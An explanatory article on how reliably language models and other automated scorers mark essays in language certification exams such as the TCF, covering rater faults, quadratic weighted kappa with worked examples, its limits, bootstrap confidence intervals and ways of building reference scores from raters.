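# How reliably language models score essays in language certification exams

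## How certification exams mark essays, and where machines come in

A language certification exam is a standardized test that certifies how well a person can use a language. Universities, immigration authorities and employers use the certificates when deciding whom to admit, naturalize or hire. Most of these exams include a writing part, which trained examiners, known as raters, score. Rating takes time and money, and raters do not always agree, so researchers and exam providers have worked for decades on automated essay scoring, in which a program scores the essay. The newest of these programs are language models. They include encoders such as BERT, which turn a text into numbers that a further step uses to predict the score, and generative models such as GPT and Claude, which write out a score in response to instructions.

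### What hangs on the result

The *test de connaissance du français* (TCF), a French exam run by the public agency France Éducation international, is a typical case. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) reports that candidates from 88 countries, with 207 languages among them, took its computer-based version in 2024. The TCF places each candidate on the six-level scale of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, which the Council of Europe defined and exams in many languages use. The official candidate handbook, *Manuel du candidat au test de connaissance du français (TCF)* (Bureau des tests, 2024), describes the levels roughly as follows.

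| Level | What a person at this level can do |
|---|---|
| A1 | Handle simple, concrete everyday situations, if the other person speaks slowly |
| A2 | Understand isolated sentences on familiar matters and communicate in routine situations |
| B1 | Get by when travelling, talk about personal interests, briefly explain a plan or an idea |
| B2 | Follow the main points of a complex text and argue an opinion clearly and in detail |
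| C1 | Understand long, demanding texts with implicit meaning; express complex matters fluently and in good order |
| C2 | Understand practically everything without effort and express fine shades of meaning |

The TCF has no pass mark, and each institution that accepts the certificate sets its own. Under the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Arrêté du 22 décembre 2025 relatif à la justification du niveau de maîtrise* (2025), people who use a language test to apply for French nationality have needed B2 since 1 January 2026. A companion order, the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Arrêté du 22 décembre 2025 relatif à la justification de la maîtrise du français* (2025), sets A2 for a multi-year residence permit and B1 for a resident card. Some applicants to the first year of a French university need a TCF with the writing part, and foreign doctors can use one in their application to practise.

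Canada divides the scale more finely. The TCF reports writing as a mark out of 20 as well as a level, and the Canadian immigration department, IRCC, converts the mark into a Canadian benchmark level. According to IRCC's *Language test results*, a writing mark of 9 gives benchmark level 6 and a mark of 10 gives level 7. The Federal Skilled Worker Program requires level 7 in all four skills from anyone whose first official language is French. A mark of 10 or 11 earns four immigration points, 12 or 13 earns five, and 14 or more earns six. A one-mark scoring error between 10 and 11 therefore doesn't change the points, but marking a 10 as a 9 can make the applicant ineligible. Candidates also now have less chance to contest an error. According to Alliance Française's *Re-evaluation request of the TCF Test* (2026), France Éducation international no longer accepts requests to re-mark exams taken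 on or after 1 September 2026.

### From essay to score

A candidate for the Canadian version of the TCF has sixty minutes to write three texts: a message of 60 to 120 words, an article or letter of 120 to 150 words that recounts an experience, and a text of 120 to 180 words that compares two points of view on a social question. The raters have long experience of teaching and assessing French as a foreign language and have passed a selection test. The agency trains them on this exam and keeps checking the quality of their marking.

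Raters use a rubric that lists the criteria and describes each level. The TCF's criteria are linguistic (range of vocabulary, grammar, spelling and sentence complexity), pragmatic (coherence and development of the topic) and sociolinguistic (whether the text suits the situation). If a text is off topic, a task is missing or the candidate ignores the required length, raters may award "A1 not reached", no matter how good the French is.

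Until October 2024, two human raters read the three texts independently and gave each text a level, from "A1 not reached" to C2. A fixed rule turned these six ratings into the final mark and level. If the two raters were more than one level apart, as with B1 and C1, a third rater stepped in, a procedure known as adjudication. Since October 2024, according to France Éducation international's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for TCF candidates*, a program called FIDELIA has supplied one of the two ratings and a person has supplied the other.

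Adjudication catches large disagreements between raters but not the more common small ones. Wilkens and colleagues assembled 27,683 TCF essays with the ratings given by the exam's own raters. Both raters chose the same level on 14,141 essays (51%), differed by one level on 12,750 (46%) and differed by two on 791 (3%). These figures probably overstate agreement a little, because the researchers kept an essay only if the raters agreed on it or at least one of them had given it the candidate's final overall level. This rule could remove only essays on which the raters disagreed. The researchers also balanced the sample across the six levels, which a live exam session does not do. Still, one-level differences are common among trained raters, and the third rater never sees them. Pooling six judgements reduces their effect on the candidate's result, but may not reduce it enough near a pass mark.

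A TCF rater gives each text a single overall level, using the criteria as a guide. In other exams, raters score each criterion separately, and the scores are then combined. In the academic writing test of LANGUAGECERT, an English-language exam provider, raters score task fulfilment, grammar, vocabulary and organisation from 0 to 8 each (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025, *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*). The four scores add up to a total out of 32 for each task, and the final task score is the mean of two raters' totals.

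Suppose an essay is marked out of 8 on each of four criteria and earns 6 for task fulfilment, 3 for grammar, 5 for vocabulary and 6 for organisation. Its total is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. If the exam counted grammar twice, the same essay would get 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, and would fall below a pass mark of 60%. The criterion scores therefore contain information that the total loses, but marking each criterion separately also gives a human rater or a machine more chances to make a mistake.

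### The ordinary faults of raters

Training reduces the differences between raters but does not remove them. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) lists the best-documented faults, and the essay with scores of 6, 3, 5 and 6 can illustrate most of them.

Severity is a general tendency to score too low compared with other raters or a trusted reference; its opposite is leniency. A severe rater might give the essay 5, 2, 4 and 5, which takes four points off the total. Eckes calls this the most pervasive and damaging of the faults. In his chapter in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), he says it exposes candidates to the "luck of the draw", meaning that the same essay earns more from one rater than from another.

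Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of an essay influences all the criterion scores. A rater who finds the essay decent on the whole might give it 5, 5, 5 and 5. The total is still 20, so checking totals would not reveal that the scores no longer reflect the weak grammar. In an exam that counts grammar twice, the halo would add two points.

Some raters avoid the ends of the scale. They give a 6 to an essay that deserves an 8, and a 3 to one that deserves a 1. Measurement specialists call this central tendency, and it hurts the best candidates and helps the weakest. When a machine scorer uses a narrower range than raters do, scoring weak essays too high and strong ones too low, this is usually called score compression.

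Drift is change in a rater's scoring over time. A rater who gave an essay a 20 in the first week of a marking session may give an equally good one an 18 in the third, because they are tired or because a run of strong essays has raised their standard.

A rater can also be harsh or lenient only in certain cases, for example with one type of task, one criterion or one group of candidates. Eckes classifies this as rater bias. The rater's average can still look normal.

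A second rater helps with some of this, since the mean of a severe rater's score and a lenient rater's score is about right. But if both raters are severe, their scores will agree closely, the exam won't call in a third rater, and the essay's score will be too low. Eckes notes that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. Most machine scorers learn from raters' scores, so a program trained on severe raters' scores will also score essays too low.

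### What a machine scorer takes in and how a score comes out

The oldest kind of machine scorer works from hand-built features. Its designers choose properties of a text that a computer can count, such as the number of words, the average length of a sentence, the variety of the vocabulary or the number of errors. The program computes these for a set of essays that raters have already scored, and a statistical procedure, in the simplest case linear regression, finds the weights that best reproduce the raters' scores. An invented formula for the European levels, with A1 as 1 and C2 as 6, might be

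predicted level = 2.5 + 0.01 × (words) − 0.2 × (errors per 100 words).

An essay of 150 words with five errors per 100 words comes out at 2.5 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 3.0, which is B1. Countable features correlate with proficiency. In the TCF essays, Wilkens and colleagues found rank correlations with the reference level of −0.79 for the occurrence of errors, 0.64 for vocabulary diversity and 0.43 for sentence length. But the formula doesn't measure what the essay argues, and a candidate who knows that length raises the score can pad the essay.

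An encoder works from the text itself. Its developers first train it on a very large body of ordinary writing, from which it learns how words are used in context. It then turns an essay into a long list of numbers, and a small additional layer maps those numbers to a score. Further training on essays that raters have scored adjusts the layer and, usually, the encoder too. The output is either one number, which the program rounds, or a probability for each level. If the probabilities are 0.05 for A2, 0.55 for B1, 0.38 for B2 and 0.02 for C1, the essay gets B1. Many working systems combine an encoder with computed features of the text. The LANGUAGECERT scorer computes readability, vocabulary and grammar features and feeds them, along with the numbers from a BERT model that its developers had trained on scored essays, into a regression that predicts each criterion separately. The developers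 trained its second version on 2,232 scored scripts.

A prompted LLM is a generative model that has not been trained on the exam's essays. Its prompt contains the rubric, the task, the candidate's text and perhaps a few scored essays as examples. The model writes an answer that includes a score, often with reasons, and a short program extracts the score. Apart from any examples in the prompt, the model has not been adjusted to match raters' scores on the exam. It can therefore be used on a new exam the same day, but it may score more harshly or leniently than the raters do. The same essay may also get different scores on different runs, because generative models usually choose each word partly at random.

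A fine-tuned LLM is the same kind of generative model, trained further on essays that raters have scored. This training makes the model more likely to output the score that raters gave an essay. When it marks, it receives much the same text as a prompted LLM and produces its score the same way, but its standard for a B1 comes largely from the exam's own raters and reflects their faults.

In 1966 Ellis Page introduced Project Essay Grade, which used regression to predict human scores from surface features such as sentence length, word count and punctuation. E-rater, built for the business-school admission test GMAT, followed in 1998. It and similar feature-based systems later worked alongside human raters on exams such as the TOEFL and the GRE. Pearson's English test, by contrast, used the Intelligent Essay Assessor without human raters. From about 2016 researchers replaced hand-built features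 with neural networks that learned directly from the words. The first trials of BERT, in 2019 and 2020, were discouraging, but variants with better training methods or added features soon did well. In 2023 Atsushi Mizumoto and Masaki Eguchi scored essays with GPT-3, a generative model now several generations old, and it matched the reference score exactly on 52% of them.

### What a validation study has to settle

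An essay's true level can't be measured directly, so a study of a machine scorer has to compare the machine with a reference score from one or more raters, who have the faults described above. Most studies summarize the comparison with one figure, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large disagreements most. A framework that Williamson and colleagues published in 2012, and that Wilkens and colleagues adapt for the TCF, requires much more evidence. The evidence must show that the machine's scores reflect the qualities the exam is meant to test, agree with human scores, relate to other measures of the same ability in the way human scores do, and generalize to new tasks and candidates. It must also show that decisions based on the scores are sound and fair to different groups.

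Evidence of this sort generalizes poorly. An encoder's results on French essays with two ratings each are a weak guide to how a prompted LLM will score English academic essays. The standard also depends on the intended use. A machine that is good enough to give one of two ratings, with a person ready to adjudicate, may be a poor choice to mark alone. A validation study should therefore test whether a particular machine's score can acceptably replace a rater's for a particular exam and use.

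## Computing agreement with quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest way to compare a machine's scores with a rater's is to count matches. Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same score from both, and adjacent agreement is the share whose two scores are at most one level apart. Both figures are easy to understand, but they can be high even when the machine's scores don't depend on the essays. Suppose raters give 45 of 100 essays a 3 on a five-level scale and give another 48 a 2 or a 4. A program that gives every essay a 3 would reach 45% exact agreement and 93% adjacent agreement.

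The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how far two scorers' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. His first version treats every disagreement alike, so giving a 5 to a level-1 essay counts the same as giving it a 2. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of its size. This suits exams, where an error of three levels usually does far more harm than an error of one.

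### The formula

If the scale has K levels, and the rater gives an essay level i while the machine gives it level j, the disagreement has the weight

(i − j)² / (K − 1)².

The weight is 0 when the scores match and 1 when they lie at opposite ends of the scale. On a five-level scale an error of one level counts 1/16, two levels 4/16, three levels 9/16 and four levels 1. Then

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement).

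The observed disagreement is the average weight over all the essays. The expected disagreement is the same average, taken over many random shuffles of the machine's scores among the essays. Shuffling keeps the number of 2s, 3s and 4s the machine gave but breaks any link between score and essay. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than with shuffled scores, and a negative value means worse than that.

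### A worked example

Take 100 essays on levels 1 to 5. The rater's levels are in the rows and the machine's in the columns.

| Rater's level | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Machine gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
| 3 | 6 | 33 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 45 | 25 | 100 |

The scores match on 20 + 33 + 16 = 69 essays, so exact agreement is 0.69. The scores on the other 31 all differ by one level, so adjacent agreement is 1.00.

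The expected disagreement is calculated from the row and column totals. The rater put 45% of the essays at level 3 and the machine put 30% at level 2, so by chance 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5% of the essays would get a 3 from the rater and a 2 from the machine. Doing this for every combination of levels and sorting the results by distance gives the following.

| Levels apart | Squared distance | Essays observed | Essays expected by chance |
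|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69 | 33.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 48.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 16.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1.90 |

The observed mean squared difference is 31/100 = 0.31. The expected one is (48.30 + 4 × 16.25 + 9 × 1.90)/100 = 1.304. The weights also divide both numbers by (5 − 1)² = 16, which cancels in the ratio. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.31/1.304 = 0.76.

Unweighted kappa uses only the exact matches, 69 observed against 33.55 expected, and comes to (0.69 − 0.3355)/(1 − 0.3355) = 0.53. Linear weights, which count the distance between scores without squaring it, give 0.64. Quadratic weights give 0.76 for the same scores, so a kappa is hard to interpret when a study doesn't name the weights.

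### What raises and lowers QWK

A little algebra shows what QWK depends on. The mean squared difference between two sets of scores equals

var_h + var_m − 2cov + (mean_h − mean_m)²,

where h stands for the human rater and m for the machine. Shuffling the machine's scores brings the expected covariance to zero and leaves the other terms as they are. Putting the two expressions into the formula gives

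QWK = 2cov / (var_h + var_m + (mean_h − mean_m)²).

The variances measure how widely each scorer spreads the essays over the scale. They are averages over all the essays, so the divisor here is 100 rather than 99. The covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The last term is the gap between the two scorers' averages, which grows when the machine is harsher or more lenient than the rater.

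In the example, the means are 2.94 for the rater and 2.95 for the machine, the variances are 0.756 and 0.548, and the covariance is 0.497. QWK is 0.994/1.304, which is again 0.76. The machine's variance is lower because the machine never gives a 1 or a 5.

Because the formula includes the variances, QWK depends on who sat the exam as well as on how accurately the machine scores. In a more uniform group of candidates, the rater's and the machine's scores might both have a variance of 0.35 and the same mean. If the machine's mean squared error is still 0.31, its QWK is 1 − 0.31/0.70 = 0.56. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of automated scoring of argumentative essays, uses a common set of labels in which 0.40 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial". By those labels, the machine's agreement with the rater has dropped from substantial to moderate, even though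 its scoring is no less accurate.

A wide spread of scores can also raise a machine's QWK. In the TCF study by Wilkens and colleagues, a plain encoder had a mean squared error of 0.50 and a QWK of 0.89 on the essays balanced across the six levels. If the human and machine scores each had a variance of 0.756, as for the rater in the example, the same error would give a QWK of 0.67. Scores in the balanced TCF sample vary so much that a machine could place every essay exactly one level off, some too high and some too low, and still get a QWK of about 0.78 if the total spread of scores stayed the same.

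For the same reason, QWK figures for a subset of similar essays are hard to interpret. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares scores from three language models with those of three human annotators, warns that agreement within a narrow band of scores mostly reflects the restricted range and isn't informative about validity.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Many studies report a correlation instead of QWK or alongside it. Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. In the example it is 0.497/(0.870 × 0.740) = 0.77. It measures how closely the paired scores follow a rising straight line, whatever the line's height or slope. The correlation would not change if the machine took two points off every essay or halved all the gaps between its own scores.

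Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, with tied essays sharing an average rank. It also ignores the distances between scores, because it uses only the order of the essays. In the example it is 0.79.

QWK differs from the two correlations when a machine always scores one point lower than the rater (which requires an extra level at the bottom of the scale). Both correlations are 1, even though every score is wrong. With a variance of 0.756 for each scorer, QWK is 1.512/(1.512 + 1) = 0.60.

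| Scorer | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement | Pearson | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine in the example | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Errors of the same size, uniform group | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Rater's score minus one | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Always level 3 | 0.45 | 0.93 | undefined | 0.00 |

When the correlation is positive, QWK can't exceed it, and the two are equal only if the means and the spreads match. Reporting both helps show why the scores disagree. If QWK is well below the correlation, the machine's scores are too low or too high on average, or spread too widely or too narrowly, and rescaling them may fix much of the problem. If both are low, the machine is putting the essays in the wrong order, which rescaling can't fix. In the example the two are nearly equal, so almost all of the disagreement comes from errors on individual essays.

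Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that rescaling the machine's scores to match the raters' mean and standard deviation maximizes QWK but may not be the best choice on other measures. In the example, stretching the scores this way, before any rounding, would raise QWK from 0.76 to 0.77 and the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.34. Exam providers might still prefer the stretched scores, because a machine can lower its squared error by keeping its scores near the middle of the scale.

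Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies of generative models. They recorded QWK from 38 of them and, where it was unavailable, a Pearson or Spearman correlation from another 22. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. QWK depends on the mix of candidates, so some of that range probably reflects differences between the sets of essays rather than between the models. The studies that report only a correlation can't show whether the model's scores were too high or too low, and these errors can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that twelve prompted LLMs all correlated between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores on Brazilian essays, although the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on a 0 to 1000 scale.

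### The usual thresholds

To decide whether agreement is good enough, researchers mostly rely on limits from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which came out of the American testing organization ETS:

- The QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
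- The standardized mean difference, which is the machine's mean minus the raters' mean, divided by the standard deviation of the raters' scores, should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

The figure of 0.70 comes from a rule about variance. Casabianca and colleagues explain that at 0.70 the machine accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest is error. This is strictly true of a correlation but only loosely true of QWK. For example, the machine that always scores one point low accounts for all of the variance but has a QWK of 0.60. The choice of one half is also a convention. It doesn't depend on where an exam's pass mark lies or how a wrong score affects a candidate.

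The machine in the example has a QWK of 0.76 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01. It meets all three limits as long as the QWK between two raters is no more than 0.86. Yet it gives the wrong level to 31 essays out of 100, including every essay at levels 1 and 5. The mean difference is close to zero because the four weakest essays gain a level, the three strongest lose one, and the other errors also cancel out. A QWK of 0.70 could leave 45 essays in 100 off by one level if both variances are 0.756 and the means are equal.

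A standard based on human agreement may be low, even though it sounds stricter than a fixed number. The two TCF raters had a QWK of 0.83 with each other, so a machine would need 0.73. Yet they chose the same level on only about half of the essays, and their unweighted kappa was 0.40. Rater errors also lower both the QWK between humans and the QWK between machine and human. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) therefore uses the reliability of a dataset's human scores to estimate the highest QWK a machine could reach on it.

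The limit on the mean difference catches consistently harsh or lenient marking, which QWK can miss when candidates vary widely. With the spread of scores in the balanced TCF sample, a machine that marked everyone one level too low would still have a QWK of about 0.82, but its standardized mean difference would be around −0.7, more than four times the limit.

These checks can mislead even when used together. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01 on which the machine scored only 0.25 out of 1 on a measure that corrects for rater error. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, not for machines that mark alone.

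### The case against QWK, and the case for keeping it

*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) is the most detailed critique of QWK in essay scoring. The study used ASAP, a public collection of American school essays, each scored by two raters. Its automated scorers were statistical models that combined an encoder's output with twelve computed features of the text.

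They first varied how they combined the two raters' scores into one reference score. For one writing task, the best scorer had a QWK of 0.68 when the reference was the higher of the two scores or their mean, and 0.70 when it was their sum. The scorer met the usual threshold only with the sum, although the raters' scores were the same each time. Across all six tasks they tested, the sum gave this scorer its highest QWK.

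Doewes and colleagues attribute this to the longer scale, but rounding is a more likely cause. A longer scale can't explain it alone, because doubling every score multiplies each term of the QWK formula by four and leaves the result unchanged. Rounding matters because the mean of a 3 and a 4 is 3.5, which has to be rounded to a whole level before computing kappa in the usual way, while their sum, 7, needs no rounding. Whatever the cause, exam providers should decide how to combine raters' scores before looking at any QWK.

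They also constructed a case in which two raters agree on more than 99% of 1,000 essays but have a QWK of only 0.49. Nearly all of these essays get a 9 from both raters. In another test, they edited a real table of machine and human scores on a scale from 0 to 3, which had 66% exact agreement and a QWK of 0.765. Shifting more of the matches to score 1 lowered QWK to 0.599, although the number of matches stayed the same. Then moving the largest block of matches to an end of the scale raised QWK to 0.855.

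These results show that QWK is a poor measure of how often a machine is right, but it may still be a good measure of whether the machine can tell essays apart. In the example with 1,000 essays, only five received a score other than 9 from at least one rater, and the two raters agreed on just one of those five. If the exam is meant to find the few candidates who don't deserve a 9, a QWK of 0.49 describes the raters' agreement more fairly than 99% does. Moving the matches to different points on the scale changes the variance of the scores, and therefore how much disagreement chance would produce. The mean squared error gives the size of the errors without adjusting for chance.

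In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) tested QWK on real and synthetic data and found that it gave unstable or misleading values for certain combinations of dataset size, imbalance between levels and score range. They favour variants of Kilem Gwet's AC2 coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently and so doesn't drop sharply when most essays are at the same level.

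This stability can make a bad machine look good. With quadratic weights, AC2 is 0.95 for the machine in the worked example and 0.92 for the program that gives every essay a 3, even though that program's QWK is 0. An exam that has to distinguish between candidates needs a measure that gives such a program a low score.

QWK also has the advantages of penalizing large errors heavily and falling when a machine is too severe. Researchers have used it for so long that most earlier results exist in no other common form. It makes sense to keep it and report other results alongside it. Doewes and colleagues recommend looking at the full table of human and machine scores, and they found that linear weights gave the steadiest results when the reference score changed. They also say that the 0.70 threshold was set for quadratic weights and doesn't apply to other kinds of kappa. *Beyond Holistic Scores*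 adds a rank correlation and weighted F1, an average of the accuracy at each level.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, looked at how 24 papers on language models as judges reported agreement. Most of their analysis concerns yes-or-no judgements. When there are only two outcomes, as in pass-or-fail decisions, Pearson and Spearman correlation are equal, so reporting both adds no evidence. For ordered scores such as essay levels, they recommend weighted kappa or a similar measure.

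Their advice on the table of scores matters just as much. The table shows whether the machine's errors were too high or too low, which QWK can't show because it stays the same if the human and machine scores swap places. They also ask researchers to state how often the model gave no valid score and what happened to those cases. A prompted LLM that returns no valid score for the 40 hardest essays out of 100 may get a high QWK on the other 60. Researchers should also state whether they pooled all the scores or computed kappa separately for each criterion and averaged the results, because the two methods can give very different figures.

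### How certain is the figure?

A QWK from 100 essays would have been different with another 100. The bootstrap, a method of repeated resampling, shows by how much:

1. Draw 100 essays at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some essays will appear several times and others not at all. Keep each essay's human and machine scores together.
2. Compute QWK for this new set.
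3. Repeat the procedure several thousand times. *M-GATE* used 5,000 repetitions for its correlations.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

For the worked example, the interval runs from about 0.68 to about 0.83. Although the machine's kappa is 0.76, 100 essays aren't enough to rule out a true value below the 0.70 threshold. With 1,000 essays in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.74 to 0.78.

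QWK is even less stable when few essays fall at the ends of the scale. Scores far from the mean contribute a lot to the variance, so adding or removing a few essays at the top or bottom can noticeably change QWK. The example has only three essays at level 5, and about one resample in twenty contains none of them.

The researcher should resample units that are independent of each other. A model that mis-scores one of a TCF candidate's three texts may well mis-score the others, so the researcher should draw candidates and keep each candidate's texts together. Several criterion scores on one essay should also stay together. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that resampling each judgement separately makes the interval too narrow when errors on the same essay are positively correlated.

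The difference between machine–human and human–human agreement also needs a confidence interval. If two raters and the machine have all scored the same essays, the researcher can compute both QWKs on every resample and record the difference. Subtracting one published QWK from another doesn't show whether a gap of 0.08 might really be 0.15.

An interval computed by resampling essays reflects only the uncertainty from which essays were in the study. It leaves out the variation between a prompted LLM's runs unless the researcher has the LLM score each essay several times and resamples the runs too. Resampling also doesn't correct the reference scores. If they all come from one severe rater, every resample contains the same severity.

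## Building reference scores from raters

When researchers use agreement measures such as QWK, they treat the human score as correct and any difference from it as machine error. But trained raters often give the same essay different scores, so part of the apparent machine error is rater error. Researchers validating a model need to estimate how large that part is.

### How much of a score is error

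Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, splits a rater's score into a true score and an error. The true score is the average that a very large number of the exam's trained raters would give the essay. It includes the effect of any standard that all the raters share, even a wrong one. The error is whatever is specific to one rater's reading of one essay.

Two independent ratings per essay are enough to estimate the size of raters' errors, even though nobody can observe the true scores. The difference between the two ratings contains both raters' errors, so half of the mean squared difference estimates the error variance of one rater. Suppose a second rater marks the 100 essays from the worked example, and the mean squared difference is 0.30. The estimated error variance is then 0.15. Subtracting this from the variance of the first rater's scores, 0.756, leaves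 0.606 for the variance of the true scores.

The QWK formula then gives the expected agreement for different comparisons, assuming that all raters are equally accurate and equally severe and that the means are unrounded.

| Scorer | Reference | Expected QWK |
|---|---|---|
| The machine in the example | One rater | 0.76 |
| The machine in the example | Mean of two raters | 0.81 |
| One rater | Another rater | 0.80 |
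| One rater | Mean of two other raters | 0.84 |
| One rater | Mean of two raters, one of them the same person | 0.95 |
| A machine that always gives the true score | Mean of two raters | 0.94 |

The machine's 0.81 is higher than the raters' 0.80 only because the machine was compared with a more accurate reference. A rater compared with the same kind of reference would reach 0.84. A rater whose own score is part of the reference would get a higher figure than even a perfect machine.

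Uto derived general formulas for the QWK that a perfect machine would reach against the mean of two raters' scores, and for the QWK of a machine exactly as accurate as one rater. He applied them to ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, in which two raters from a pool of 26 scored each essay on six criteria. On average, the two raters had a QWK of 0.50 with each other. A machine as accurate as one rater would reach 0.58, and a perfect one 0.82. Uto's own BERT scorer reached 0.54, so it was less accurate than a single rater even though its QWK was higher than the raters' QWK with each other. He warns that the highest possible QWK may be lower than his formula gives if raters share biases, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error.

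Rater error can also make a machine look better than it is. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example that applies easily to pass-or-fail decisions. If raters decide 90 out of 100 essays correctly, a perfect machine will agree with them on 90. A machine that repeats all ten of their mistakes and makes ten others will also agree with them on 90, although it is right on only 80. This is a real risk in essay scoring, because most machines learn from the same raters whose scores later serve as the reference.

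### Choosing essays and collecting ratings

The essays should be a random sample from the live exam, because QWK depends on the spread of scores. In *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4*, Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (2023) instead used a simple classifier to estimate the level of each Duolingo English Test essay and drew equal numbers from each estimated level, since a random sample would have contained too few essays at A1 and C2. Their two raters had a QWK of 0.87. The test's candidates cluster around B1 and B2, so the same raters would probably have had a lower QWK on a random sample. Researchers who need more essays at the extremes can collect them separately and use the random sample for the main result. The random sample should include blank, unfinished and off-topic answers, since the model will receive such answers in use.

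Next, the researcher should keep whole writing tasks out of training. Researchers call such a task a prompt, though the word now also means the instructions to a generative model. A machine trained on hundreds of answers to one task can learn which words good answers tend to contain, and this knowledge is useless when the exam replaces the task. Wilkens and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jin and colleagues in which QWK was 0.225 lower when the machine had not trained on the task. A random split of the essays hides this loss, because answers to the same task appear in both training and testing. For a prompted LLM, the rule also covers the scored examples in its instructions and any essays the researchers used to improve the wording. If candidates write several texts, all of one person's texts should stay on the same side of the split.

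Raters should score the essays without seeing each other's scores or the machine's. Assigning raters at random from a large pool prevents one severe rater from marking all the essays from one group or task. If the budget doesn't cover two ratings for every essay, the essays that get a second rating should be chosen at random. Choosing the ones the first rater was unsure about would make the raters look less reliable than they are.

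Human–human and machine–human agreement have to be measured on the same essays to be comparable. In the Duolingo study, the two raters' QWK was 0.87 on the 389 essays that both had scored. GPT-4's QWK with the first rater was 0.81 on 1,175 essays, when the model was given one example essay per rating category. Some of the 0.06 gap may reflect a difference between the two sets of essays.

### Combining the ratings

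The simplest reference score is the mean of the ratings. If the raters' errors are independent, the mean's error variance is inversely proportional to the number of raters. In the example, this variance falls from 0.15 with one rater to 0.075 with two and 0.017 with nine.

Exams that use adjudication also have an adjudicated score. This score can still contain small errors, as well as mistakes that both raters made, because neither leads to a third rating. In some exams, a senior examiner also moderates the marks by reviewing them and changing some.

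Comparing the machine's scores with moderated final scores shows how well it reproduces the exam's official results. The final score usually contains less random error than one rater's score, so the machine agrees with it more closely than with a single independent rater. The original raters' agreement with the final score rises even more, because their own scores contribute to it and a moderator who has seen their marks may hesitate to move far from them. A fair comparison between the machine and human raters needs new raters who had no part in the final score. In the TCF, official marks since October 2024 also depend partly on the FIDELIA program, so they are not a purely human reference.

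Neither averaging nor adjudication allows for the fact that some essays happen to go to severe raters. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates each rater's severity and removes its effect. The model describes the odds that an essay gets level k rather than the level below:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = quality of the writing − difficulty of the task − severity of the rater − threshold of level k.

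Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.0 on the model's scale, the task has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold for B2 is 0.5. With a lenient rater, whose severity is −0.5, the log-odds of B2 over B1 are 1.0, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1. With a severe rater, whose severity is +0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the odds are even. A computer program estimates all these quantities together from the whole set of ratings. It can then calculate the score the essay would have received from a rater of average severity. This adjusted score becomes the reference.

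The ratings must overlap for this to work. If two groups of raters never score the same essays or candidates, low scores from one group could mean severe raters or weak writing, unless the exam assigned the essays at random. The raters must also be consistent, because the method can't correct the scores of an erratic rater. Eckes, in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, found that raters in this German exam differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent, which is the situation the method suits best. The method measures severity relative to the other raters, so a panel that is too severe as a whole looks normal. Severity can also drift, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, so an estimate from one session may not hold in the next.

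Researchers therefore need to check that the model fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of ratings of summaries, checks the gaps between actual and predicted ratings, whether the model separates good texts from poor ones precisely enough, and whether raters use every level of the scale.

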